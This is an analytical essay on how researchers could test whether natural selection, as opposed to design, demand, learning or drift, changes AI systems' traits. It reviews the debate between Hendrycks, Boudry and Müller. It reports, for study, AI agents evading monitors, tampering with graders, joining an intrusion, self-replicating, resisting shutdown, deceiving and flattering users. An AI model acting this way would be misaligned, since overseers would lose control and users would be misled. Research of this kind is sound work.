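# How to test whether natural selection is changing the traits of AI systems

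## The selection argument and the explanations it competes with

Natural selection is the process by which a heritable trait becomes more common because its carriers leave more descendants than other members of the population. Biologists developed the idea to explain organisms, but it doesn't require genes or living tissue, and people soon extended it to machines. Samuel Butler's article *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, and predicted that machines would come to rule the world.

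Today the argument concerns AI systems, mainly language models (the programs behind chatbots) and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code, browsing the web or operating other software. Developers replace these systems often, other people copy, modify and republish some of them, and most versions fall out of use. A number of writers expect this turnover to favour systems that deceive people or escape their control, whatever the developers intend. Critics reply that developers and customers decide which systems spread, and do not want to spread deceptive ones. So far both sides have relied mostly on argument. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the warnings as largely abstract and reports an experiment that bred populations of agents to get some data.

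### Hendrycks's two premises

Most later writers are responding to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between states erodes safety measures until a design's survival depends on little except its success. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. A developer who builds a considerate system does not change this, because someone else's less considerate system will outcompete it.

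Behaviour is "selfish" in the technical sense used here if it helps an agent's own information to propagate, often at others' expense. It needs no motive. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without intending to, drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and takes in the fluke. Hendrycks applies the word to AI in the same way, and quite broadly. He says that when an AI automates a task and leaves a person jobless, this is often selfish behaviour without any intent.

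This definition of selfishness is so broad that it would seem to cover an honest, cheap translation program that spreads widely and puts translators out of work. Evidence of selfishness in this sense therefore doesn't establish deception or power-seeking, which need separate evidence.

Hendrycks illustrates how the process might work with a story, which he labels fictional, about companies that give their agents goals together with side-constraints. One company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The two agents behave alike most of the time, but the second has more options and does better on the rare occasions when an undetected crime is advantageous. Other companies copy the better performer, and constraints weaken across the whole population. Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly because the amount of change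 depends on the number of generations, and software can go through many in a short time. He also expects the process to reinforce itself, since selfish agents would take control away from people and leave them less say over which agents come next. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that the process depends on.

In that story, one person writes the looser constraint, and another looks at the results and decides to copy it. Much of the later criticism starts from these human decisions.

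### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks bases his claim that natural selection applies to AI on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970.

- Variation: the members of a population differ. A bank and a games company may each fine-tune the same model, which means training it further on their own material, and end up with two agents that plan and behave differently.
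- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones. This is obvious where someone copies or fine-tunes a model. Hendrycks argues that it holds even for models trained from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.
- Differential fitness: variants propagate at different rates. A more accurate or more efficient agent wins more adopters, and rival developers imitate it.

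AI development plausibly meets all three conditions. Hendrycks adds that the Price equation, an identity describing how the average value of a trait in a population changes, formally justifies each one.

Meeting these conditions doesn't show that selection has a large effect, because the conditions are minimal and a process can meet them to very different degrees. Hendrycks requires only some similarity between one version and the next. If versions are only a little similar and spread at slightly different rates, selection occurs, but it might account for a hundredth of the change in some trait while developers' decisions account for the rest.

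Knowing that a population satisfies Lewontin's conditions is also not enough to predict which trait will change or in which direction. Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations of twenty agents that answered arithmetic problems. The agents all used one language model and differed only in their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before any question). When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt took its place. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in a market that fined wrong answers, and fell from 37% to 10% in one that ignored mistakes and charged for the length of the output, although both populations satisfied the conditions.

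In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote Lewontin's original wording of the conditions for natural selection, which requires fitness itself to be heritable. Parents that leave many descendants must tend to have offspring that do the same. It is not enough for offspring to resemble their parents in other ways. A successor might inherit a chatbot's tone and habits of error but not its popularity, if that popularity came from a launch campaign that the successor never gets.

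### Five explanations for one change

Suppose careful measurement confirms that chatbots have become more flattering, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. Two years ago, a user who shared a weak poem got a list of its faults, and now the same poem gets praise. At least five explanations would fit this change.

According to the selection explanation, people copied or kept flattering versions more often than blunt ones because they were flattering. For example, a company might test ten versions of its assistant on its users, keep the one people return to most, and build the next ten from it, without asking why people return.

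The design explanation is that developers decided on the change. They wrote guidelines for a warmer assistant and trained it to follow them.

Under the demand explanation, users or buyers wanted more praise and asked or paid for it, and developers supplied it.

The learning explanation is that a single system changes through training, feedback or reasoning, without variants replacing one another. For example, human raters like answers that agree with them, so training a model towards answers they score highly makes it more flattering. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) as showing that optimising for human approval produces sycophancy at the expense of accuracy.

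Drift is change caused by chance in which models get copied. A few thousand hobbyists might build on whichever model tops a download page on the day they begin, and that model might happen to flatter users. Flattery then spreads even though it didn't cause the model to be copied. Chance of this kind has a larger effect when people copy from fewer models.

A trait that spreads because it accompanies a selected trait is easy to mistake for one that spreads by drift. If the hobbyists chose the model because it was cheap to run, and it also happened to flatter, then selection acted on cost and flattery spread with it. When the link between two such traits is lasting, biologists call the change in the second trait a correlated response. The collapse of accuracy in the market that charged for output is a clear example. Nobody had put a price on right or wrong answers, but the model tends to get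 sums right by writing out the steps, so prompts that shortened its output also made its answers less accurate.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and selection is especially hard to distinguish from demand. Hendrycks treats a product's success with buyers as a form of fitness. On that reading, every popular product is a case of selection, and demand is no longer a rival explanation. A useful test has to distinguish the two, which is possible when nobody wanted the trait. For example, users might ask for candour but return more often to a version that flatters them, while the company keeps whichever version has the better retention figures.

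### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) grant that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely mainly on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include how faithfully copying preserves traits, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success (a "smooth" fitness landscape), and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Populations that score high on every dimension are paradigm cases of natural selection. Others are marginal cases, such as most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating.

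Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so traits spread between lineages as well as from parent to offspring. New versions may also differ greatly from their predecessors. Most important to their case, people with some understanding of the systems direct the changes. That makes AI development resemble animal breeding, in which breeders select the traits they want. If people select for docility and obedience, even ruthless competition among AI systems can have docile winners. Writing for Human Progress, Boudry distinguishes domestic from feral by who controls reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely.

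How reassuring this is depends on what AI's breeders actually select for, which is not always what they intend. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes strong pressure from companies, regulators and consumers for obedient and helpful systems, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". On this account, flattery is a result of domestication going too far, and probably few of the breeders wanted it.

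### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends, and they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, an artificial world of small programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, where parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

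The breeder scenario is roughly what Boudry and Friederich call domestication, and the ecosystem scenario is what they call "going feral". The disagreement is about how safe breeding is and how close AI is to going feral.

On safety, Müller and colleagues object that farm animals are a poor comparison. According to a caption from their paper, reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, people bred animals and plants for traits that do not affect human control over their reproduction, but will probably select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. His example shows that skill at a task need not bring a wish to dominate. It is weaker evidence about agents that can run code and reach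 other machines, because a chess program's strength gives it no means of acting outside the game.

They also disagree about how to describe selection by many independent breeders. Anyone can download, modify and republish an open-weight model, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence which variants spread. Müller and colleagues write, in a passage that Boudry quotes, that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, a platform that later adopts the model may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry replies that crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. He says that a system bred to manipulate, by people who want it to, is harmful in the way that cigarettes are, and that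 the harm comes from human intentions.

This seems right for a criminal who orders a deceptive agent, but it works less well for a platform that asks for engagement and gets flattery. Boudry himself notes that traditional breeders often selected unconsciously, and good intentions offer little protection when breeders do not know what they are selecting.

Rapid change in a trait is poor evidence of selection, because AI systems may change very fast while selection causes only a small part of the change. Two claims based on the same facts could therefore both be correct. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" because of sideways borrowing and deliberate redesign. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, presents the inheritance of acquired traits and improvement by design as reasons why AI could evolve faster than organisms do.

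### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, which *PNAS* published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argued that the authors had overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry*. They appeal first to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. That principle bears on what governments should do while the facts are uncertain, not on whether selection is at work.

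Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Deception, whether it evolves or emerges in training, gives a system leverage over people, and that could help it gain the ability to replicate. Self-replication has already happened in experiments. Müller and colleagues cite one report of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instruction, and another of models copying themselves onto machines whose vulnerabilities they had exploited. They say that this is not yet a result of evolution. A system that can copy itself makes an ecosystem scenario possible, but selection also requires copies that differ in heritable ways and survive or replicate at different rates.

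In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that judging by outward traits was normal in all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing of genetics. That is historically fair, but it does not resolve the worry about rare failures. He goes further on deception, arguing that language models only appear to deceive, because a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on how successfully it deceives anyone.

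This empirical claim may well be false. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could get an AI adopted. If customers keep an agent partly because it overstates what it has accomplished, its propagation does depend on deceiving them. Boudry's earlier essay makes the more defensible claim that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, so deception does a model more harm than good. That can hold only for deception that somebody notices. According to the same essay, a truly Darwinian account would require that deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that deceptiveness be heritable and raise fitness in the environment where selection happens.

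There is little dispute about the worst case. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. According to an explainer by Rob Brooks on Stuff, Müller and colleagues recognise that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. Boudry endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He also accepts their warning that imperfect eradication would favour the agents that best survive it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he disagrees with them about the likely outcome, and expects a long arms race like the one between malware and antivirus software, with domesticated AI systems hunting feral ones.

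The debate lacks an agreed way to tell when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other. In a second letter to *PNAS*, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking five properties of a deployed system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in a heritable form, whether it can vary them, whether rewards or market performance select among the results, and whether it can access outside resources such as browsers and cloud computing. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and model merges. Rana and Singh want these records for regulation, but they are just as necessary for testing whether selection is occurring, because without them it is hard to tell a trait that spread by copying from one that arose separately in each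 system.

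## What each explanation predicts that the others do not

Lineage records like those Rana and Singh propose would show which systems descend from which, but not why one line flourished while another died out. To learn why, a researcher has to write down beforehand what each explanation predicts, then look at the cases where the predictions differ.

Each column of the table shows how we would rate the observations if a single explanation accounted for nearly all of the change. An "expected" observation would be likely, a "possible" one may or may not occur, and a "surprising" one would need some extra assumption to explain it. These ratings are rough judgements, and some could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

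| Observation | Selection | Design | Demand | Learning | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trait spreads that developers did not want | possible | surprising | possible | possible | possible |
| A trait that harms users persists, and its carriers get more copies than harmless rivals | expected | possible | possible | possible | surprising |
| The mix of traits shifts, and nobody made a matching decision | expected | surprising | possible | expected | expected |
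| Variants replace one another while each stays the same | expected | possible | possible | surprising | expected |
| The trait stops gaining ground once an experimenter makes copying random | expected | surprising | possible | surprising | surprising |
| A trait that nobody priced moves, run after run, with one that somebody did | expected | possible | possible | expected | surprising |
| Agents resist shutdown and gather resources | expected | possible | possible | expected | surprising |
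| The trait jumps on the date of a documented decision to change it | surprising | expected | possible | surprising | surprising |
| Sellers who share no code all move towards what buyers ask for | possible | possible | expected | possible | surprising |
| The trait changes inside a system that nobody has replaced | surprising | possible | possible | expected | surprising |
| Repeats from the same starting point end in different places | surprising | surprising | surprising | possible | expected |

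Only two rows mark selection alone as "expected", the one about harmful traits whose carriers get more copies and the one about random copying. The random-copying row is more useful because that result would be surprising under three of the four rival explanations.

The table omits fierce competition because it does not show that selection is under way, though people often treat the race between AI companies as a sign that it is. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes selection pressures from competitive pressures, which can exist even where adaptation is impossible. For example, two companies might compete for every customer with products that never change.

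The explanations also overlap in practice. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a future in which AI systems design their successors, so that traits depend both on human engineering and on how well earlier systems propagated their descendants. At first, humans would still decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. If a manager gives more computing power to whichever lineage scores best, without asking why it does, the trait behind the scores spreads by selection even though a human decides every allocation.

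### Three signatures and their rivals

If a trait spreads that developers did not want, that is strong evidence against design but almost no evidence for selection, because training alone also produces unwanted traits. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of abandoning it. Concealment became more common against the experimenters' wishes, and this did not require any model to outcompete another.

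A researcher could separate learning from selection here by measuring each version before and after training, then tracking the released versions. If the trait appears during training, learning explains it. If the released versions don't change, but those with the trait make up a growing share of the copies, selection becomes a serious candidate. Demand could also explain that growth, since customers may want something the original developer refuses to supply and get it from someone else's modified copy. Interviewing those customers or checking what they searched for would help show whether demand is responsible.

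If developers control a trait, it should become rarer once they object to it. Boudry's essay for Human Progress describes companies reacting frantically when a chatbot encourages suicide or entices people to leave their spouses, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. A trait that keeps returning after developers remove it is better evidence of some persistent pressure, although that pressure might come from the training method.

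Another proposed sign of selection is a trait that harms users and persists because it helps its carriers spread. An observer can usually see the harm and the persistence, but not why the trait persists. Hendrycks mentions the companies that imitated TikTok and pushed addictive short clips on their users. Those users may regret the hours they lose, but they keep watching, so demand explains the clips about as well as selection does. Hendrycks also describes how Microsoft made Internet Explorer necessary for certain websites and prevented users from removing it. Being hard to remove was bad for users and helped the browser survive, but Microsoft had designed it that way on purpose.

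A researcher could test the demand explanation by offering people two versions of a system that differ only in the harmful trait, and telling them about the harm. If people prefer the harmless version, but the harmful one is still copied more in ordinary use, demand is a poor explanation. If the harmless version instead spreads just as well in ordinary use, the harmful trait was not causing the spread, and was perhaps a correlated response to selection on something else.

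The remaining signature, a shift in how common traits are without any matching decision, is the weakest of the three because drift and learning routinely produce it too. So does mutation bias, a tendency of the copying process to change traits in one direction.

Alongside their two markets, Pilgrim and colleagues ran control populations in which no agent earned or paid anything. Each round, they removed two of the twenty agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen prompts. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds, and average output grew from 310 to 383 tokens (the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out that the language model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. Someone who saw only the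 rising accuracy might well have attributed it to selection.

The table has no column for mutation bias. In most rows it behaves like learning, since both change what a system is like rather than which systems get copied. But mutation bias acts between a parent and its copy, so it can change a population even if no individual ever changes. The best way to distinguish mutation bias, drift and selection is to repeat the whole history. Under drift, the repeats change in different directions. Mutation bias moves them all in the same direction whether or not copying depends on the trait, while selection does this only if copying depends on the trait.

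### Sharper signatures

Learning is an unlikely explanation if variants replace one another while each one stays the same. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, only the make-up of the population changed. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule, so they could not have adjusted to it.

Pilgrim and colleagues contrast this with Ying and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), in which agents bid for contracts. The agents developed deceptive strategies, misrepresented their capabilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent was reflecting on its results and rewriting its own instructions, so this was learning, although the outcome resembles Hendrycks's forecast. A graph of average deception over time could look identical in the two kinds of experiment, and researchers would need the histories of individual agents to tell them apart.

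If systems are replaced but don't change individually, drift or mutation bias could still explain why a trait spreads. The direct way to test for both is to make copying random and see whether the trait still becomes more common.

By this test, selection clearly caused the collapse of accuracy in the market that charged for output. Accuracy there ended at 10%, against 67% under random copying, so any bias in the rewriting must have been pushing accuracy up. The result is less clear for the market that fined wrong answers, where accuracy rose by 57 percentage points, because it also rose by 29 points under random copying. As much as half of the rise may therefore have had nothing to do with the fines. Half is probably too high, since the control replaced agents more often (two per round, against an average of 0.74), which gave any bias more opportunities to accumulate. The difference in final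 accuracy between this market and the control was still statistically significant, but the difference in answer length (443 tokens in the market against 383 in the control) was not. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave open what caused the fourth, the longer answers.

A platform could randomise which of several models its new customers receive by default, then check whether the trait still spreads among those customers. This would only partly substitute for rerunning the AI industry with random copying, which nobody can do.

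Shifts in traits that nobody asked about are a further clue. If developers and buyers get what they ask for, there is no particular reason for such a trait to shift, and one shifted a lot in the market that ignored mistakes. But training can also shift traits that nobody asked about. Pilgrim and colleagues cite El and Zou (2025), who fine-tuned agents for audience approval and found that harmful behaviour also increased, and Betley and colleagues (2025), whose models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Such a shift therefore supports selection only if there is also evidence that the individual systems did not change.

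### Power-seeking

Power-seeking alone does not show that selection has taken hold, because a learning explanation also predicts it. Hendrycks expects successful agents to preserve themselves and seek power. The older instrumental convergence argument leads to the same prediction without involving a population. According to this argument, almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and controls resources, so a sufficiently capable system has a reason to do both. Lo and Zhao cite Omohundro (2008) for a version of it. In another essay, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Instrumental convergence is a learning explanation because the trait comes from training and reasoning inside one system.

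A LessWrong post, *non competitive superintelligence*, says that instrumental convergence and natural selection both predict a self-interested superintelligence. Hendrycks relies on both. He uses instrumental convergence when he says that agents will develop self-preservation because they cannot achieve their goals unless they continue to function. He also makes an argument purely about selection. If one AI is simple to deactivate and another is so tightly integrated into daily operations that deactivating it is inconvenient, people are more likely to switch off the first. The second is therefore more likely to remain, even if it has no goal of surviving.

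Selection and instrumental convergence make different predictions about when an AI system should resist shutdown. Selection requires a history in which people discarded the systems that were easy to remove and kept or copied the others. Instrumental convergence requires no such history, so it could produce resistance in the first capable model that anyone built. That resistance should also depend on the task, which a researcher could test by giving an agent a job that it completes by shutting itself down. An agent that resists shutdown only as a means to its goal should then stop resisting, while a habit left by selection would be more likely to persist. Persistence would not be conclusive evidence of selection, however. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, and a model could presumably pick up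 a dislike of being switched off in the same way.

Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which much of the activity of roughly 1,200 agents in a capability evaluation went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 agents took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. Agents pursuing a high score might do this because it helps them get one, or, conceivably, earlier rounds of development favoured models with such tendencies. The incident alone gives no way to choose between these explanations.

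How strongly power-seeking supports selection depends partly on how plausible one finds instrumental convergence. Boudry says that it rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are linked. Heylighen rejects it altogether because he thinks real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function (the measure of value that a goal-directed system would maximise). If he is right, one of the main alternative explanations for power-seeking fails, and power-seeking becomes better evidence for selection. But his objection seems too weak. Even if a system cannot calculate the best possible plan, it does not need that plan to work out that it can't finish a job after someone switches it off.

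### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if one explanation is correct, divided by its probability if the other is correct. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher is comparing selection with learning as the main cause of a trait, and initially gives selection a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. She then finds that agents with the trait resist shutdown, which she would have expected with probability 0.8 under selection and 0.7 under learning. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so the odds rise from 0.33 to 0.38, and her probability for selection rises from 25% to just under 28%.

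Next, she makes copying random, and the trait stops becoming more common. She had given this result a probability of 0.8 under selection and 0.1 under learning, so it multiplies the odds of selection by 8, from 0.38 to about 3.05. The probability of selection rises from 28% to 75%.

More reports of agents resisting shutdown could also have raised her probability. Ten reports, if all independent, would multiply the odds by about 3.8 and take her from 25% to 56%. But this relies on the small difference between 0.8 and 0.7. If the probability under learning were also 0.8, the ratio would be 1 and the ten reports would not change the odds. Also, reports about models that share training data or methods are not independent.

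Resistance to shutdown may still be good evidence against a third explanation, drift. If chance alone would produce resistance with probability 0.05, then resistance is 16 times as likely under selection as under drift, and 14 times as likely under learning as under drift. Observing it should make the researcher much more confident that something other than chance is responsible, but leave them almost as unsure as before whether the cause is selection or learning.

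### Whether selection favours selfishness at all

The table marks power-seeking as "expected" under selection, which follows Hendrycks. Several writers would dispute that entry.

Ramsey and Tao deny that selfishness is what makes evolving AI dangerous (*Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, *Philosophy of Science*, 2026). The claim is not meant as reassurance, since Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. If Ramsey and Tao are right, a search for selfish traits could find nothing while evolution was causing some other kind of harm. The market that charged for output may be an example. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread through it, and customers would have ended up with cheap answers that were nearly always wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues say that this resembles selfish behaviour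 in Hendrycks's sense, but no agent was pursuing its own interest, and a researcher looking for deception or ambition would have found neither.

Lo and Zhao show mathematically that selection can favour AI systems that help people. In their model, an "aligned" instance of an AI uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a "self-directed" one uses everything to replicate itself. General gratitude does not stop the self-directed type from taking over, because if helping humans merely makes humanity richer, every lineage benefits but only the helpful one gives up resources. However, instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure may hit all of them at once. If humans then preferentially restore the instances that have been helpful, alignment works as a kind of insurance.

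Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a normal round each aligned instance leaves one copy and each self-directed instance leaves three. In a round with a shared failure, humans restore every aligned instance and no self-directed ones. Over one round of each kind, a fully self-directed lineage grows threefold and then disappears. A fully aligned lineage stays the same size. A lineage in which every new generation is three-quarters aligned grows by a factor of 1.5 and then shrinks to 0.75 of that, for a net gain of 12.5%. The mixed lineage outgrows both pure ones, even if no instance cares about people or reasons about them.

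Lo and Zhao find, however, that when humans supply only restoration, selection favours no alignment at all if people are too inaccurate in deciding which systems to restore, or if AI systems become able enough to restore themselves. When humans punish self-direction but evaluate systems imperfectly, weak penalties do not discourage it, and very strong ones make appearing aligned or evading control more advantageous than complying. These results come from a model, not from any existing population of AI systems, but they imply that we cannot predict selfishness or helpfulness from selection alone, without knowing who restores or copies the systems and what those people can observe.

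The opposite forecast to Hendrycks's is that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument suggests this, and Heylighen reaches a compatible view from a theory of living things. Organisms have to maintain themselves or die, and evolution has given them drives to do so. A language model produces outputs for others and takes its goals from their prompts, so he thinks it has no intrinsic motivation to preserve itself or dominate anyone. If people keep such a system only while it pleases them, selection will probably produce one that agrees with them and flatters them.

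But Hendrycks also expects flattery, as one way for an AI to appear useful, so more flattering chatbots would fit both forecasts. The forecasts should differ only when pleasing the user conflicts with staying in use. For example, a user already inclined to leave might ask an assistant whether to cancel the subscription and switch to a cheaper rival that would serve equally well. A submissive assistant would agree, while a selfish one in Hendrycks's sense would give the user reasons to stay. Before counting the second answer as support for Hendrycks, one would have to check that the company had not told its assistant to retain customers.

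## Defining the population and splitting a change into its parts

To check whether flattering assistants leave more copies than blunt ones, a researcher first has to decide what counts as an assistant, what counts as a copy, and which assistants to compare. These decisions can change the answer she gets from the same records, so she should make them before looking at the results.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lists four things that underlie any claim about selection. In a study of flattery they might be:

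- The unit of selection, which is whatever leaves copies. This could be one published model.
- The arena, which is the set of units under comparison. This could be every model that people fine-tuned from one base model and published in 2025.
- The character, or trait. Here it is the share of answers that flatter the user, on a fixed set of questions.
- The target, which is the quantity that serves as fitness. This could be the number of further models that people build from each one.

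The population has to include models that failed. If a researcher samples only models that are still in use, the sample leaves out those that selection removed, and the survivors may look much alike.

### Candidates for the unit

People can copy several parts of an AI system, and some are much easier to trace than others.

| What spreads | Who copies it | How faithfully | Can anyone record its parents? |
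|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a model's trained parameters) | Developers, and anyone at all if the model is open-weight | Exactly, until someone fine-tunes or merges them | Yes, if the publisher names the source |
| System prompts | Companies, hobbyists, and programs that write prompts | Exactly if pasted, loosely if rewritten | Possible, but nothing in the text shows where it came from |
| Agent configurations (prompt, tools, memory and code around a model) | Developers, and agents that edit their own code | Exactly as files, though behaviour changes if the underlying model does | Yes, where software logs each version |
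| Training data | Developers who reuse datasets or train on another model's output | Exactly as files, though models may learn different things from them | Partly, since one model may draw on a great many sources |
| Design practices | Engineers, through papers, shared code and imitation | Loosely | Hardly ever |

Weights are the most convenient unit. Copying errors are so rare in digital files that new variation must have another source, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear what it is. In today's weights, variation comes mostly from fine-tuning and merging (combining the parameters of two or more models). People do both deliberately and know which models they started from, although many who upload models to Hugging Face don't record it.

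Prompts are harder to trace. Two companies can each write "be warm and encouraging" without either having seen the other's prompt. A prompt's effect also depends on the model, so a company could copy the text exactly without getting the trait.

It is easier to trace the parent of an agent configuration if a program does the copying, because the program can log the parent of every variant it makes. For example, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, test each new version and build on the ones that do well.

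It is hard to identify a model's parents when they include training data and design practices. The study of human culture has the same problem. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. A model trained on text from millions of web pages does not descend from any of them in a way that anyone could usefully count.

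Nettle also points out that two people who discuss an idea change each other's minds repeatedly, so neither is the other's ancestor. This problem goes away if the units are performances of a song, because a later performance can't influence an earlier one. Similarly, two AI companies may borrow from each other for years, but a model released in March can't descend from one released that June, so releases make better units than companies.

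### Drexler's objection

Some would say that whole AI systems are the wrong unit. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Training keeps the parameter settings that reduce errors on its tasks. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently and procedures that reliably produce useful systems. No one is optimising for a system's own persistence at any of these levels.

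Training differs from biological evolution in that even a bad intermediate state helps show how to adjust the parameters next, whereas an organism that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants and its failure contributes nothing further. Drexler adds that many AI products are now temporary assemblies of models, sometimes dozens, that start up for one task and then disappear. It is hard to see what would survive in such a case. He concludes that drives for self-preservation do not arise by default, although models can learn to imitate them from human writing.

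Drexler seems right about what happens during training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, changes one system rather than replacing some variants with others, so it counts as learning under the definitions used here.

But after training, people choose which finished systems to release and which to build on. Drexler himself writes that developers deploy systems according to how well they serve human purposes, and he compares this to breeding animals. These choices give some whole systems more descendants than others, so any heritable trait that influences the choices can spread, even if nobody trained a system to preserve itself. His objection is therefore a much better argument against expecting survival drives than against expecting selection. In a footnote, he also warns that economic pressure on AI systems and the companies behind them could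 produce self-preserving behaviour.

His point about temporary assemblies affects the choice of unit. If a product calls on twenty models for a minute at a time, people keep and copy the configuration that determines which models it calls, so a researcher should track the configuration.

### Measuring fitness without measuring the trait

A researcher needs to measure flattery and fitness separately to avoid a circular argument. Otherwise, she might see flattery spreading, conclude that flattering models must be fitter, and then use their fitness to explain why flattery spread. She can score flattery by putting the same questions to every model before the period of copying begins, with graders who do not know which models are popular. She can then measure fitness from records of which models people copied or built on.

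User ratings would be a poor measure of fitness here. People who enjoy flattery will give flattering models high scores, so the ratings partly measure the trait again. High ratings may well cause copying, but she still has to count the copies to measure fitness.

The number of descendants a model leaves also depends partly on luck. Gardner suggests removing the effects of chance by defining fitness as the expected number of descendants, averaged over everything that might have happened. For example, a model that leaves three descendants might have been expected to leave one. Estimating the expected number requires many models with the same trait, or repeated runs from the same starting point.

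She also has to decide how much weight to give each member of the population. Gardner notes that the weights need not be equal, and for AI there are at least four reasonable choices. Counting each model once shows what developers and hobbyists are building. Weighting by downloads shows interest, but counts people who never run the model and automated systems that download it every night. Weighting by users shows how many people encounter the trait. Weighting by tokens reflects how much text each model produces, which is risky in a study of flattery because praise adds words and could therefore give a flattering model a larger weight.

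Whether researchers count models or users can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt model has 900,000 users and a flattering one has 100,000. Over a year, people build one new model from the blunt one and three from the flattering one, then retire the old models. All the blunt model's users move to its successor, and the flattering model's users spread themselves over its three successors. Flattering models have gone from half of all models to three-quarters, but they still have 10% of the users. A researcher who chose the weighting after seeing these results could report either strong selection or none.

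Deciding how to divide the population raises a similar problem. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the Price equation to online collaboration to compare the strength of selection under different divisions of the population. Someone testing the selection argument should choose one division and one weighting in advance, and report any others as secondary.

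### The Price equation

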